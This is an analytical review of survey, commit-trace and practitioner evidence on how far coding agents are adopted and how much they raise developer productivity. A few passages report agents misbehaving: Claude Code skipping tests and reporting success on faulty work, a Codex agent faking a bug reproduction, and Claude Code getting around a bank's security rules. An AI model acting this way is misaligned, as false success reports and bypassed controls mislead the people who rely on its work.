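In the BTOS supplement, firms that used AI reported how it had affected their total employment over six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. When the bureau first asked, two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. Weighting the answers by employment makes little difference, so the result is not due to thousands of small firms outnumbering a few giant companies that made large cuts. Only firms that use AI were asked this question, so the 2.0% amounts to well under 1% of all employers.

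Answers about a firm's total headcount give little information about developers in particular. If a wholesaler with 800 employees leaves two programming vacancies unfilled because agents now do the work, the manager filling in the survey will probably tick "did not change".

Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and spending more on it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment. Firms with broader use of AI were also doing better commercially. Neither result shows what AI caused. Firms that are doing well have money to spend on new tools, and Jarmin, a senior Census Bureau economist, warned in a 2026 talk, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, that such surveys can't easily establish causes.

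According to Tabarrok, 64% of adopters had not changed their business to use AI. Fifteen per cent had trained existing staff, another 15% had developed new workflows, and about 1% had hired people with AI skills. Most of these firms are well short of the first stage of adoption, in which a company changes its process around the tool.

### What executives say

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing panels, three of them run by central banks. The organisers of the American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys of managers.

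In these surveys, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text, create images and process data. The executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week using AI, but this figure does not measure how much their developers use it.

The result that sceptics quote most is about productivity. Asked about the past three years, 89% of executives reported that AI had had no impact on sales per employee at their firm, and more than 90% reported none on employment. (They expected larger effects over the next three.)

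That is good evidence that AI had not transformed many companies by early 2026, but weak evidence about coding agents, because most of the three years came before agents existed and few employees in most firms are developers. If the wholesaler's 50 developers are part of a workforce of 2,000, and agents let each of them do 20% more, the gain equals ten extra people, or half a per cent of the workforce. Sales per employee would rise by less than that unless the extra software brought in orders or let the firm manage with fewer staff. An executive could therefore be right to answer "no impact" for the company without knowing what had happened in the IT department.

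More recent answers are only slightly more positive. British firms told the Bank of England that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years (the Bank's November report, quoted in Heaton, *Half a per cent in three years*, 2026). That average could mean that nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 5%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and noted that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

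### Why executives report so much more AI than BTOS finds

The American part of the executive survey found that 78% of people worked at firms that used AI, while BTOS put the share of firms using AI at 18% in the same season. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is that the surveys cover and count firms differently. Firms with fewer than 50 employees made up 90% of BTOS responses but 38% of the executive survey's, and large firms use AI more. The 78% figure is also weighted by each firm's number of employees, whereas BTOS counts every firm once.

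The Census working paper, which came out a month after Allen's note, makes it possible to check how far that explanation goes:

| Measure, winter of 2025–26 | Rate |
|---|---|
| BTOS: firms using AI in a business function, each counted once | 18% |
| BTOS: the same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| BTOS: firms whose staff used AI for work tasks, weighted by employment | 41% |
| Executive survey: firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

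Weighting accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Asking about employees' tasks over six months, instead of business functions over two weeks, accounts for another nine. That leaves 37 points, so Allen's main explanation covers less of the gap than it first seemed.

Some of the remaining gap must come from who answers. A chief executive knows about the company's AI projects, while a bookkeeper may be the one who fills in the BTOS. But only 10–11% of BTOS respondents answered "do not know", and counting all of them as users would still leave most of the gap. Respondents may also differ in what they count as use. For two years BTOS asked about AI in production, and firms that remember this may still report only substantial use, whereas an executive may count a single trial. Allen adds that senior managers now feel some pressure to report that they use AI.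 He treats the executive survey as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work, which seems right. The lower BTOS figures are a better guide to how many businesses have made AI a noticeable part of their work.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In the summer of 2025 the press widely reported a much bleaker figure, that 95% of generative AI pilots had brought no measurable return. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project on AI agents that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first half of 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The sample was small and made up of people who were easy to reach, so it cannot be used to estimate a national failure rate.

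The headline figure of 95% concerns AI tools custom-built or made for one specific task. Sixty per cent of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, a fairly ordinary record for new business software. A project could also count as a failure because nobody had measured its effect.

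The same report found that about 40% of organisations had deployed a general-purpose chatbot. A subscription to Copilot or Claude Code is more like one of these chatbots than a custom system for processing insurance claims, since a developer can start using it the same day. The headline figure doesn't separate coding tools from other tools, and the interviews ended when most coding agents were only months old, so the figure can't support a claim that agents fail in 95% of companies.

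## Traces of coding agents in public code

Many coding agents leave marks in the change histories of public projects on GitHub, so researchers can look for them there without relying on surveys. By April 2026, researchers had found such marks in about a quarter of older public projects and more than 70% of new ones. But developers can turn most of the marks off, and hardly any of this code belongs to ordinary companies.

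### What an agent leaves behind

Git, the program most developers use to track changes, stores work as commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. Suppose one of the wholesaler's developers uses Claude Code to fix the same tax-rounding error in a public invoicing library, and lets the agent make the commit. The record might look like this:

```
Author:   Maria Keane
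Date:     12 March 2026
Message:  Round sales tax once, on the invoice total
          Co-Authored-By: Claude
Files:    invoice/tax.py, tests/test_tax.py
```

Claude Code adds a co-author line to commits by default, and a program can search millions of commits for that line. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) draws on 7.8 million such commits by 185,517 people over 13 months.

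The line doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. Maria may have accepted the change unread or rewritten half of it. Small differences in how she works also decide whether a researcher can detect the agent at all:

| What Maria does | What a researcher can find |
|---|---|
| Lets Claude Code commit with its default settings | The co-author line |
| Turns the line off, or commits the agent's changes herself | Nothing in the commit, but perhaps a file of instructions for the agent elsewhere in the project |
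| Has Codex open a pull request | Usually no co-author line, but a branch name starting with "codex/" and perhaps a "codex" label |
| Pastes in a function from ChatGPT | Usually nothing |

Searching for only one kind of trace can therefore miss whole products. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an October 2025 search of GitHub found about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's address but only 305 with the address for Codex, even though 2.1 million pull requests came from branches with the Codex prefix. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them.

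Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, tell an agent how a project works. Such a file shows that somebody set up an agent, but as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) points out, it doesn't prove that the agent made any commits. Some developers keep these files private by naming them in .gitignore, a list of files that Git should leave out. That list is usually public, so anyone who reads it can still find evidence of an agent.

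False alarms are rare by comparison. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and found eight clear mistakes and 19 borderline cases.

### From one project in six to one in four

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these studies, looked for traces of dozens of agents in 129,134 public projects, a tiny fraction of GitHub. Each project had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had some activity in the previous three months. The study excluded copies of other projects.

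At the end of October 2025, nearly 8% of these projects had agent files, and about another 8% had only agent commits or pull requests. The researchers have since repeated the analysis, and in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) they added a sample of newer projects:

| Projects | Date of analysis | Traces found | High estimate |
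|---|---|---|---|
| Existing by August 2025 | October 2025 | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Existing by August 2025 | February 2026 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| Existing by August 2025 | April 2026 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Started after August 2025 | April 2026 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The high estimate is meant to include projects where agents leave no trace. In February, 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. Among projects without such files, 11.5% had agent commits. If the search also found only 61% of the projects using agents in this second group, the true share there would be about 19% (11.5 divided by 0.61), which raises the overall figure from 22% to 29%. This assumes that every project with an agent file uses the agent. Some developers probably added a file, tried the agent once and gave up, which would make the correction too large.

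The February and April runs used the same method on almost the same projects, so the four-point rise in six weeks doesn't come from a change in respondents or question wording, as a rise between two surveys might. A project that tried an agent in March 2025 and then dropped it still counts as an adopter, so the series can't show how many projects have stopped using agents, only how many have ever used one.

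A project needs only one agent commit to count, so this measure is close to the "tried an agent at least once" level of adoption. Intensity of use was much lower. In February, the median project with any visible agent commits had traces of agents in 6.7% of its commits.

Younger projects were much more likely to have agent files. In February, 26% of the youngest tenth of projects had them, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth, which were at least 11 years old. Adoption also rose with size, from 7% of the smallest projects to 16% of the largest, which surprised the researchers. Large projects have more contributors, so there is a better chance that one of them adds a file. Agents' share of commits tended to be lower in larger projects.

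Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 19% of Microsoft's public projects, 7% of Google's, 5% of the Apache Software Foundation's and 2% of Meta's. By April, Microsoft's share had reached 31% and Google's 11%. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a reason to use it in public. Meta's developers may keep their agent files elsewhere, so its low figure doesn't show that they avoid agents.

Projects about AI agents had some of the highest adoption rates, along with some kinds of web development and blockchain software. Linux tools and game software were below average, though few topics had adoption rates under 10%. The programming language mattered less than the researchers expected. Agents' share of commits in C and C++, which programmers use for low-level work, was close to the median for all languages. Their share was higher in C#, a common language for business software.

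### New projects

The follow-up covered 12,794 projects that began after 29 August 2025. Adoption was more than twice as high as in older projects. The median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30%, compared with about 10% in the older projects. In a quarter of the new projects, the share was around 75% or more.

The real share may be higher. The median commit without agent marks added ten lines of code in older projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly write three times as much per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without leaving a mark. That seems likely, although people also tend to add code in larger pieces when they start a project.

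The selection rules probably inflate the adoption figure. A new project needed 100 commits, 5,000 lines and ten stars within about seven months to qualify, which is much easier with an agent. If half of all new projects used agents, and 60% of those qualified but only 20% of the rest did, three-quarters of the sample would be agent users. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias, and add that this much agent activity would be striking even if it were limited to the busiest projects.

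These projects also have little in common with ordinary business software, such as an invoicing system. Many are tools for AI agents and were built with AI agents. One developer created more projects with agent traces than Microsoft did. Among languages, the main decline was in Java, which runs a great deal of corporate software. It appeared in 0.7% of the new adopting projects, compared with 3.1% of the older ones.

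### How many commits do agents write?

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers projects closer to what an established company might maintain. Its sample is 1,226 public projects that date from before April 2020 and have stayed busy since. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of commits to these projects carried the mark of one of five agents, mostly Claude Code.

The 6% figure is probably too high for old projects in general, because every project in the sample had already received at least one pull request from an agent. But the researchers left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits, and they missed all unsigned agent work. The figure is also an average over 15 months in which use was growing, so the share in August 2026 was probably higher.

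Signatures are easy to turn off. Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor lets administrators remove its line for everyone. Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's line in its code editor in three consecutive releases, which could make Copilot's visible share jump or fall even if people work the same way as before.

Horikawa and colleagues tried to identify agent commits without using their signatures. Message length helped, because Claude Code's commit messages had a median of 73 words, compared with ten for people's. But at the best detector's chosen setting, only a third of the commits it flagged carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, but nobody can tell which. In one case, a volunteer's pull request to a media player changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent signature. The maintainer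 rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the volunteer said AI had only provided autocompletion.

Total counts are even less reliable than shares. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that all the agents they could see in commits produced over 320,000 a month. The 7.8 million commits in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* average about 600,000 a month for Claude alone.

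### Inferring AI use from the code

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) examined the code itself, rather than signatures, to estimate how much Python code AI had written in six countries. They trained a classifier to distinguish human-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) from AI-written ones that did the same job. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

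They applied it to 5 million functions by about 100,000 American developers and 60,000 from the other five countries. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, from the lead author's institute, gives the shares for the end of 2024:

| Country | Share of new Python functions written by AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
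| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The American share had been 5% in 2022. Low use in Russia and China may be due to OpenAI and Anthropic blocking access there. The Chinese figure is also less certain because many Chinese developers use Gitee, a GitHub rival that the study didn't cover.

To estimate AI's effect on output, Daniotti et al. compared the same American developers across quarters and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole rise. Their commits rose by 6.2%, while newcomers used AI more but showed no significant gain. Errors in the classifier probably make these estimates too low. But the comparison can't rule out that developers turn to AI in quarters when they would have committed more anyway, such as at the start of a new project.

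The paper came out in January 2026 and its abstract describes the 29% as current, but the data end in December 2024. Claude Code and Codex did not exist yet, so the results reflect the use of code completion and chat. Agents have since spread to at least a quarter of the older projects that Robbes and colleagues track. The classifier still works on code from newer models, though less accurately, so researchers could repeat the study.

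The estimate that AI wrote 29% of functions in 2024 measures something different from the 6% of commits in 2025 and 2026 that agents signed. The 29% comes from a classifier that detects code from any AI tool, including functions pasted from ChatGPT, and it covers only Americans writing Python.

### Which way the errors push

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers turn signatures off, or the agent adds none | Too low |
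| The search doesn't cover a new agent | Too low |
| One file or commit makes a project an adopter | Too high, if read as regular use |
| A merge combines several commits into one, and all of it counts as AI-assisted | Too high for the amount of code agents wrote |
| New projects need 100 commits to qualify | Too high |
| Projects need ten stars to qualify | Probably too high |
| Public projects stand in for company code | Unclear |

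The star rule favours visible projects. In the main sample, projects with more contributors and more discussion were more likely to have agent files, so adoption is probably lower among the obscure projects that the rule excludes. But the rule also excludes apps that people built quickly with an agent and never shared.

Robbes and colleagues think agent use is probably higher in company code than in public projects, because agents cost money and employers often pay. That is plausible for a firm that buys licences for everyone, but a bank whose security team forbids agents could easily use them less than the average public project does.

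Public code provides even less evidence about places outside the main tech centres. Daniotti et al. show that by 2024 AI coding was common well beyond the United States, with France and Germany only five or six percentage points behind. But their results don't distinguish a German developer at a Berlin start-up from one at a machine maker in a small town. Daniotti et al. find it reassuring that their American figure is similar to the shares claimed at Microsoft and Amazon, but neither is an ordinary company. Robbes et al. don't break their results down by country.

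The oldest public projects may be the closest available comparison to a firm with a system from 1998. In April 2026, about 11% of the oldest tenth of projects in the sample had agent files, compared with 29% of the youngest tenth. The comparison is loose because volunteers maintain many of the old projects, and no finance department depends on their work. The wholesaler's code is private, so none of these studies cover it, but the wholesaler could run the same searches on it and require its developers to leave the agents' signatures in place.

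## Online claims and what practitioners report

A signed commit shows that a developer used an agent, but not whether the agent helped. Most people judge that by what developers write online. Between autumn 2025 and early 2026, several prominent programmers went from dismissing agents to letting them write most of their code. Others tried the same tools at work, often on old or complicated systems, and went back to writing code by hand. When METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing at most twice as much value.

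### The winter of 2025–26

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, is the best-known convert to coding agents. In October 2025 he said that AI agents "just don't work". Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026) reports that by the turn of the year he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it.

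Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected many such accounts on his blog, calls November 2025 an inflection point. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1, followed soon after by GPT-5.2. He thinks the models improved only a little at a time but became good enough for agents to solve many harder problems.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 74% of the time. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so these aren't realistic success rates, but small improvements per step still compound over a long task.

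Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, points out that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Some of the enthusiasm in January probably also came from people discovering several months of progress at once.

Other converts gave concrete examples. In February 2026 Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code was helping him finish side projects he had abandoned a decade or more earlier. He wrote that he would have paid someone $25,000 to rebuild his personal website, and would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion he did for a friend. Max Woolf, previously a sceptic, used agents first for small scripts and eventually to rewrite much of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, in a faster programming language. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, last wrote code by hand in late 2025,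 after almost four decades of programming.

These are experienced people describing software that exists, but they could mostly choose their own projects. Nobody loses money if Ford's website breaks. His $350,000 is what the job used to cost, with a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months of work, and his friend would probably not have paid that. Woolf could check his new library's answers against those of the old one, and few business systems allow such a check.

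A blog post from 1 March 2026, *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, argues that agents became reliable over long tasks so quickly that older research no longer applies. It cites Karpathy and the president of OpenAI, along with the payments company Stripe, which reportedly ships over 1,000 AI-generated pull requests a week. None of them represents an ordinary company, and OpenAI sells a coding agent.

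The change reached well beyond a few famous names. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport reports surveying more than 300 developers that winter, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. At least some of them had written to him because they loved the tools, so the share who had made this move may be lower among developers in general.

### One month on a production system

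The owner of iximiuz Labs, a small software company, has given one of the most detailed accounts of agents working on a system with real users. Over roughly a month ending in January 2026, he added about 50,000 lines to a three-year-old codebase of 100,000 lines, mostly using Claude Code. He was impressed by the productivity gains, but also fed up with people on X claiming that anyone can now build anything in no time.

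One job was to make the system work with Google's cloud storage. This should have been easy for an agent, because the task was precise and the agent could check its work against a fast, thorough set of tests. Claude Code and Codex both failed, and ChatGPT said the encryption he needed was impossible. The next day he asked Claude Code for a version without the encryption, which mostly worked, and then asked it to add the encryption, which also worked.

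He also had Claude Code build a page where authors could edit their profiles. It wrote about 2,000 lines that ran but contained a security hole. He had explicitly asked for nicknames to be unique, but the agent didn't make them so, then skipped the relevant tests and reported success. When he listed all the faults in one long instruction, it fixed almost none of them. It did well after he undid the work and gave it the problems one at a time.

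He estimated how long some of the work would have taken by hand. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, his estimates imply these speed gains:

| Task | With agents | By hand (his estimate) | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author profiles | 2 days | At least a week | At least 2.5x |
| Google storage | 1 day | A week | 5x |
| Applying a finished redesign to five more pages | 30 minutes | A day | 16x |

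He puts the gain at 10x to 100x when he already knows exactly what to do and how. Only the last task in the table reaches that range, and he had first spent a full day with the agent working out the design on another page. The estimates for work by hand are guesses, but it is believable that the agent saved the most time when someone had already made the difficult decisions.

One practitioner usually ran a single agent, because he checked every change and could only think about one problem at a time. A second agent would also have needed its own copy of the system to test against, which he couldn't afford. Online stories about people running dozens of agents tend to leave out these limits.

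### Old code and restricted tools

The most useful complaint comes from a developer of reinsurance software who commented on Newport's article. The developer had loved using Claude Code to build a new project of their own, but had to redo most of the work they used it for on their employer's large, messy codebase. The biggest change handled one case correctly and broke all the others. The same person used the same tool on both projects, so stubbornness or a lack of skill with agents doesn't easily explain the difference.

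Old systems might be harder for several reasons. An agent starts each task without a long-serving developer's years of experience, and it can't take in a large codebase at once. Some of the necessary knowledge isn't in the code, like the tax preference of the wholesaler's Irish customers.

In *Q&A*, Skycak reports a similar problem on an unusual codebase. He noticed the recent sharp improvement in AI and enjoys using it for tasks that need little background knowledge. For other tasks, he finds it fastest to start writing the code himself and hand it over once the remaining steps are clearly laid out.

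Large companies have reported the same pattern. According to TeamDay's *How Bloomberg Deploys AI Coding Tools to 9,000 Engineers*, a second-hand summary, Bloomberg's internal surveys showed clear benefits for prototypes, tests and one-off scripts, but the gains dropped quickly once developers worked on existing systems. Bloomberg then used its agents for security patches, migrations and other maintenance that nobody wanted to do. Ordinary companies have plenty of that work, so agents may have a lot to do in old code even if they struggle to add features to it.

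Some developers ran into trouble only after months of success. A senior engineer in Silicon Valley told Newport in January 2026 that Claude Code had cut a week's task to about two days. Later that year he wrote again to say that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He blamed hard-to-spot bugs in code that looked reasonable, and admitted that it was easy to skip careful review while everyone was trying to work ten times faster. He now writes most of his code by hand.

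Another of Newport's readers, a former manager who had returned to programming, used the newer Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug. The agent produced a fix immediately, the developer spent several days reviewing it, and colleagues approved it with little trouble. A week later the developer could barely explain the fix to their manager. The code was fine, so better models won't necessarily help with this problem, though they should reduce the number of bad changes.

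Employers' rules also affect developers' experience of coding agents. Risk.net's *MUFG builds compliance-ready Claude Code* reports that the Japanese bank MUFG designed its own version because Claude Code was too good at reaching information and getting around the bank's security and compliance rules. Online accounts of the standard Claude Code therefore describe a different tool from the one MUFG's developers use.

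Other banks give some teams much more freedom. WatersTechnology's *How quants are getting the most out of Claude* describes the head of quantitative analysis at a leading US bank, who was using AI to work on a model-calibration problem without writing any code himself. He would normally have left the problem alone because it required too much experimentation.

Developers who only have access to weak tools can have honest but outdated opinions of agents. In *Claude Code*, an early 2026 discussion among Python developers, one participant called GitHub's free automated review "worse than useless" but conceded that such experiences probably gave an unfair impression of better tools. Another participant, who used Codex to review code at work, said they had never had better reviews.

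### Why online accounts mislead in both directions

In a March 2026 *Ask HN* post, svara (2026) complained that online discussions of AI tend to split into "we're all cooked" and "AI is useless". This could happen even if most developers held neither view. For example, a group of 1,000 developers might include 100 who are thrilled with agents, 100 who are furious and 800 who find them fairly handy. If 20% of the thrilled and furious developers each write one post, but only 1% of the others do, 40 of the 48 posts (83%) will come from the 20% of developers with extreme views.

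Confidentiality also affects which work appears online. The wholesaler's developers can't publish its invoicing code the way Ford can show his website. New projects also make better demonstrations, since an impressive result can appear within an hour and there are no existing customers to upset. But confidentiality hides failures too, and a bank that had to undo a month of an agent's work would be even less keen to publish the details than one whose agents did well.

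Some of the people posting have something to sell. AI companies benefit when programmers feel left behind, and consultants can offer to help them catch up. Scepticism attracts an audience too. Newport presents AI as a "normal technology", and most of the readers who commented on his article were disillusioned. But several described successful new projects, and one reported earning revenue from theirs.

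People also compare agents with different alternatives. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu examines why some developers praise AI-written tests while others call them worthless. The enthusiasts had done almost no testing before, so even a few mediocre tests were a big improvement. Developers who cared about testing compared similar output with the tests they wrote themselves. A small firm with no tests may therefore reasonably welcome tests that a bank's testing team would reject.

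Chance affects the results of small tests more than most posters realise. Luu tested a popular trick called "caveman mode", which makes the model answer tersely to save money. After two runs of one programming task, the trick appeared to cut the average cost by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%, from $24.21 to $17.97. On the other two tasks Luu tried, the same model tended to produce slightly worse results with the trick. Few people repeat a task 50 times before recommending a tool, so two developers can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model by chance.

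Luu's account shows how personal these judgements are. In 2025 a Codex agent claimed to have found the change that caused a bug and produced a convincing video as proof. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake it. Many people would have given up on agents at that point, but Luu was impressed and began using them heavily. He later built a system that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes, and a colleague reviews every one.

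First-hand accounts also go out of date quickly. Karpathy revised his October 2025 verdict after about three months. The accounts from January 2026 are now nearly a year old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several generations of models since, so complaints about clumsy code from Opus 4.5 may not apply to newer models. But the Silicon Valley engineer became more critical after months of use, and someone writing in their first week with a tool can't report problems that appear in the sixth month.

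### What researchers found when they asked

Researchers can reduce some of these distortions by asking everyone the same questions or by watching people work. Huang and colleagues did both in a study published in December 2025. They surveyed 99 enthusiasts and watched 13 developers work on their own tasks and think aloud for 45 minutes each. For the observations, the researchers sought people who had adopted AI because their workplaces required it, which makes this group more relevant to ordinary companies than the survey respondents.

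The developers found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. This closely matches the iximiuz account, even though the newer models had not yet come out. The survey respondents still liked the tools, rating their enjoyment compared with working without agents at 5.1 out of 6 on average. One, who was on disability, wrote that agents had made it possible to code again, a benefit not reflected in hours saved. Of the 99 respondents, 36 said they had tried agents out of curiosity after hearing about them from colleagues or influencers.

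*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company, 30% of them in finance and operations. Of the 57, 44 reported that AI had made them at least 25% more productive, and 26 reported at least 50%. The survey began in May 2025, so the answers mostly concern assistants rather than agents. The paper also reviewed 35 earlier surveys. Most covered ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot over short periods, with hardly any analysis of agents, so much of the research published by January 2026 described the previous generation of tools.

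In a UK government trial of coding assistants from November 2024 to February 2025, participating civil servants estimated that they saved an average of 56 minutes a day, about an eighth of a working day. This suggests that the public sector benefited from coding assistants before agents reached it, but the trial relied on those estimates and didn't establish what participants did with the time.

The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer examined how technology companies of different sizes choose their tools and found that developers' trust did more for adoption than orders from management. None of the companies had found a good way to measure productivity. Similar studies of manufacturers, town councils and small firms are scarce.

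### Three times as fast, perhaps twice as useful

People tend to report how much faster they work with AI, but AI also changes which tasks they take on. METR's survey addresses this weakness, which affects nearly all of these estimates.

Suppose a developer at the wholesaler normally does 40 hours of useful work a week. One week she spends four of those hours having an agent build an interactive dashboard of late deliveries, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. The agent makes no difference to her other 36 hours of work. Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 156 hours, so she was 3.9 times as fast. But nobody needed the dashboard, so she delivered 36 hours' worth of useful work instead of the usual 40, and the value of her work fell by 10%. If the dashboard had been worth as much as an eight-hour day of her normal work, the value would have risen by 10%, still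 far less than the increase in speed.

METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) relates two measures of speedup to the gain in value. The first is how much less time the tasks people did before AI would take now. It misses the benefit of switching to work that AI has made quick. The second is how much longer the tasks people do now would have taken without AI. It includes tasks they would never have attempted. If people choose their tasks well, the gain in value lies between the two.

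METR gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which take an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request. The old workload of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.33x. But the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain on the new workload is 1.5x.

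To calculate value, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root. Under this formula, extra pull requests add less and less unless documents increase too. In a second version of the example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| Time per pull request | Speed gain on old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain on new tasks |
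|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 1 hour to 30 minutes | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| Cut from 5 hours to 1 hour | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |

The faster AI gets at one kind of work, the more the speed gain on new tasks overstates the gain in value. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it quick. The wholesaler's dashboard is one, and it is also an exception to the rule that the gain in value lies between the two speed gains, because the developer misjudged what was worth doing.

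In the survey, conducted from February to April 2026, METR asked about value in three ways, with the wording given in the Financial Times article *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* Respondents estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, how long it would have taken without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of their current value they could deliver if they lost access to AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed. Respondents also estimated that their value gain had been 1.3x a year earlier.

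Someone who could deliver half as much value without AI should need two months without it to match one month's work with it, but respondents' answers to those two questions were often inconsistent. People evidently don't have a precise figure in mind.

The respondents also differed from the staff of an ordinary company. Only 87 of the 349 were software engineers, while 129 were academics or PhD students. METR recruited mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, far more than in JetBrains' January survey. People who used AI more reported larger gains, so a more typical group would probably have reported smaller ones.

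METR itself has reason to doubt the gains reported in the survey, because developers in an earlier experiment overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know that result well, reported the lowest value gains of any group surveyed. Their estimates may be more accurate, or the earlier result may have made them too cautious.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described achievements that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

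METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of people's work instead of their own estimates of time saved. It covered seven staff members who used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that the tool made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on their true gains, since people give agents the tasks that agents do quickly and still have the rest of their job to do.

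METR considers average value gains of 1.4x to 2x plausible for the people it surveyed, though they might have given lower answers after more thought. The Financial Times treats the figures as upper bounds, partly because jobs with less coding showed smaller gains. Developers at a bank or a wholesaler may spend much of the week in meetings and waiting for approvals, so 1.4x seems a more sensible starting point for them than the 3x speed gain, and the true figure could easily be smaller. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers, who are closer to deciding what the tools are worth, although managers who have just bought licences may not be impartial either.

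## Experiments on developers' speed and output

METR's survey respondents had to guess how much they would have done without AI. Randomised trials avoid this guess by comparing work done with and without AI, after randomly choosing which developers get the tool or which tasks they may use it on. In the largest set of trials, at three big companies in 2022 and 2023, developers who used AI completed 26% more tasks. In the best-known trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Agents have improved greatly since then, but trials have become harder to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

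### Code completion at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of GitHub's Copilot that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran while deciding how widely to adopt it. Copilot then offered only code completion, so the trials did not test agents. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group access and made everyone else wait for months. The manufacturer invited its teams to use Copilot in random order over about six weeks.

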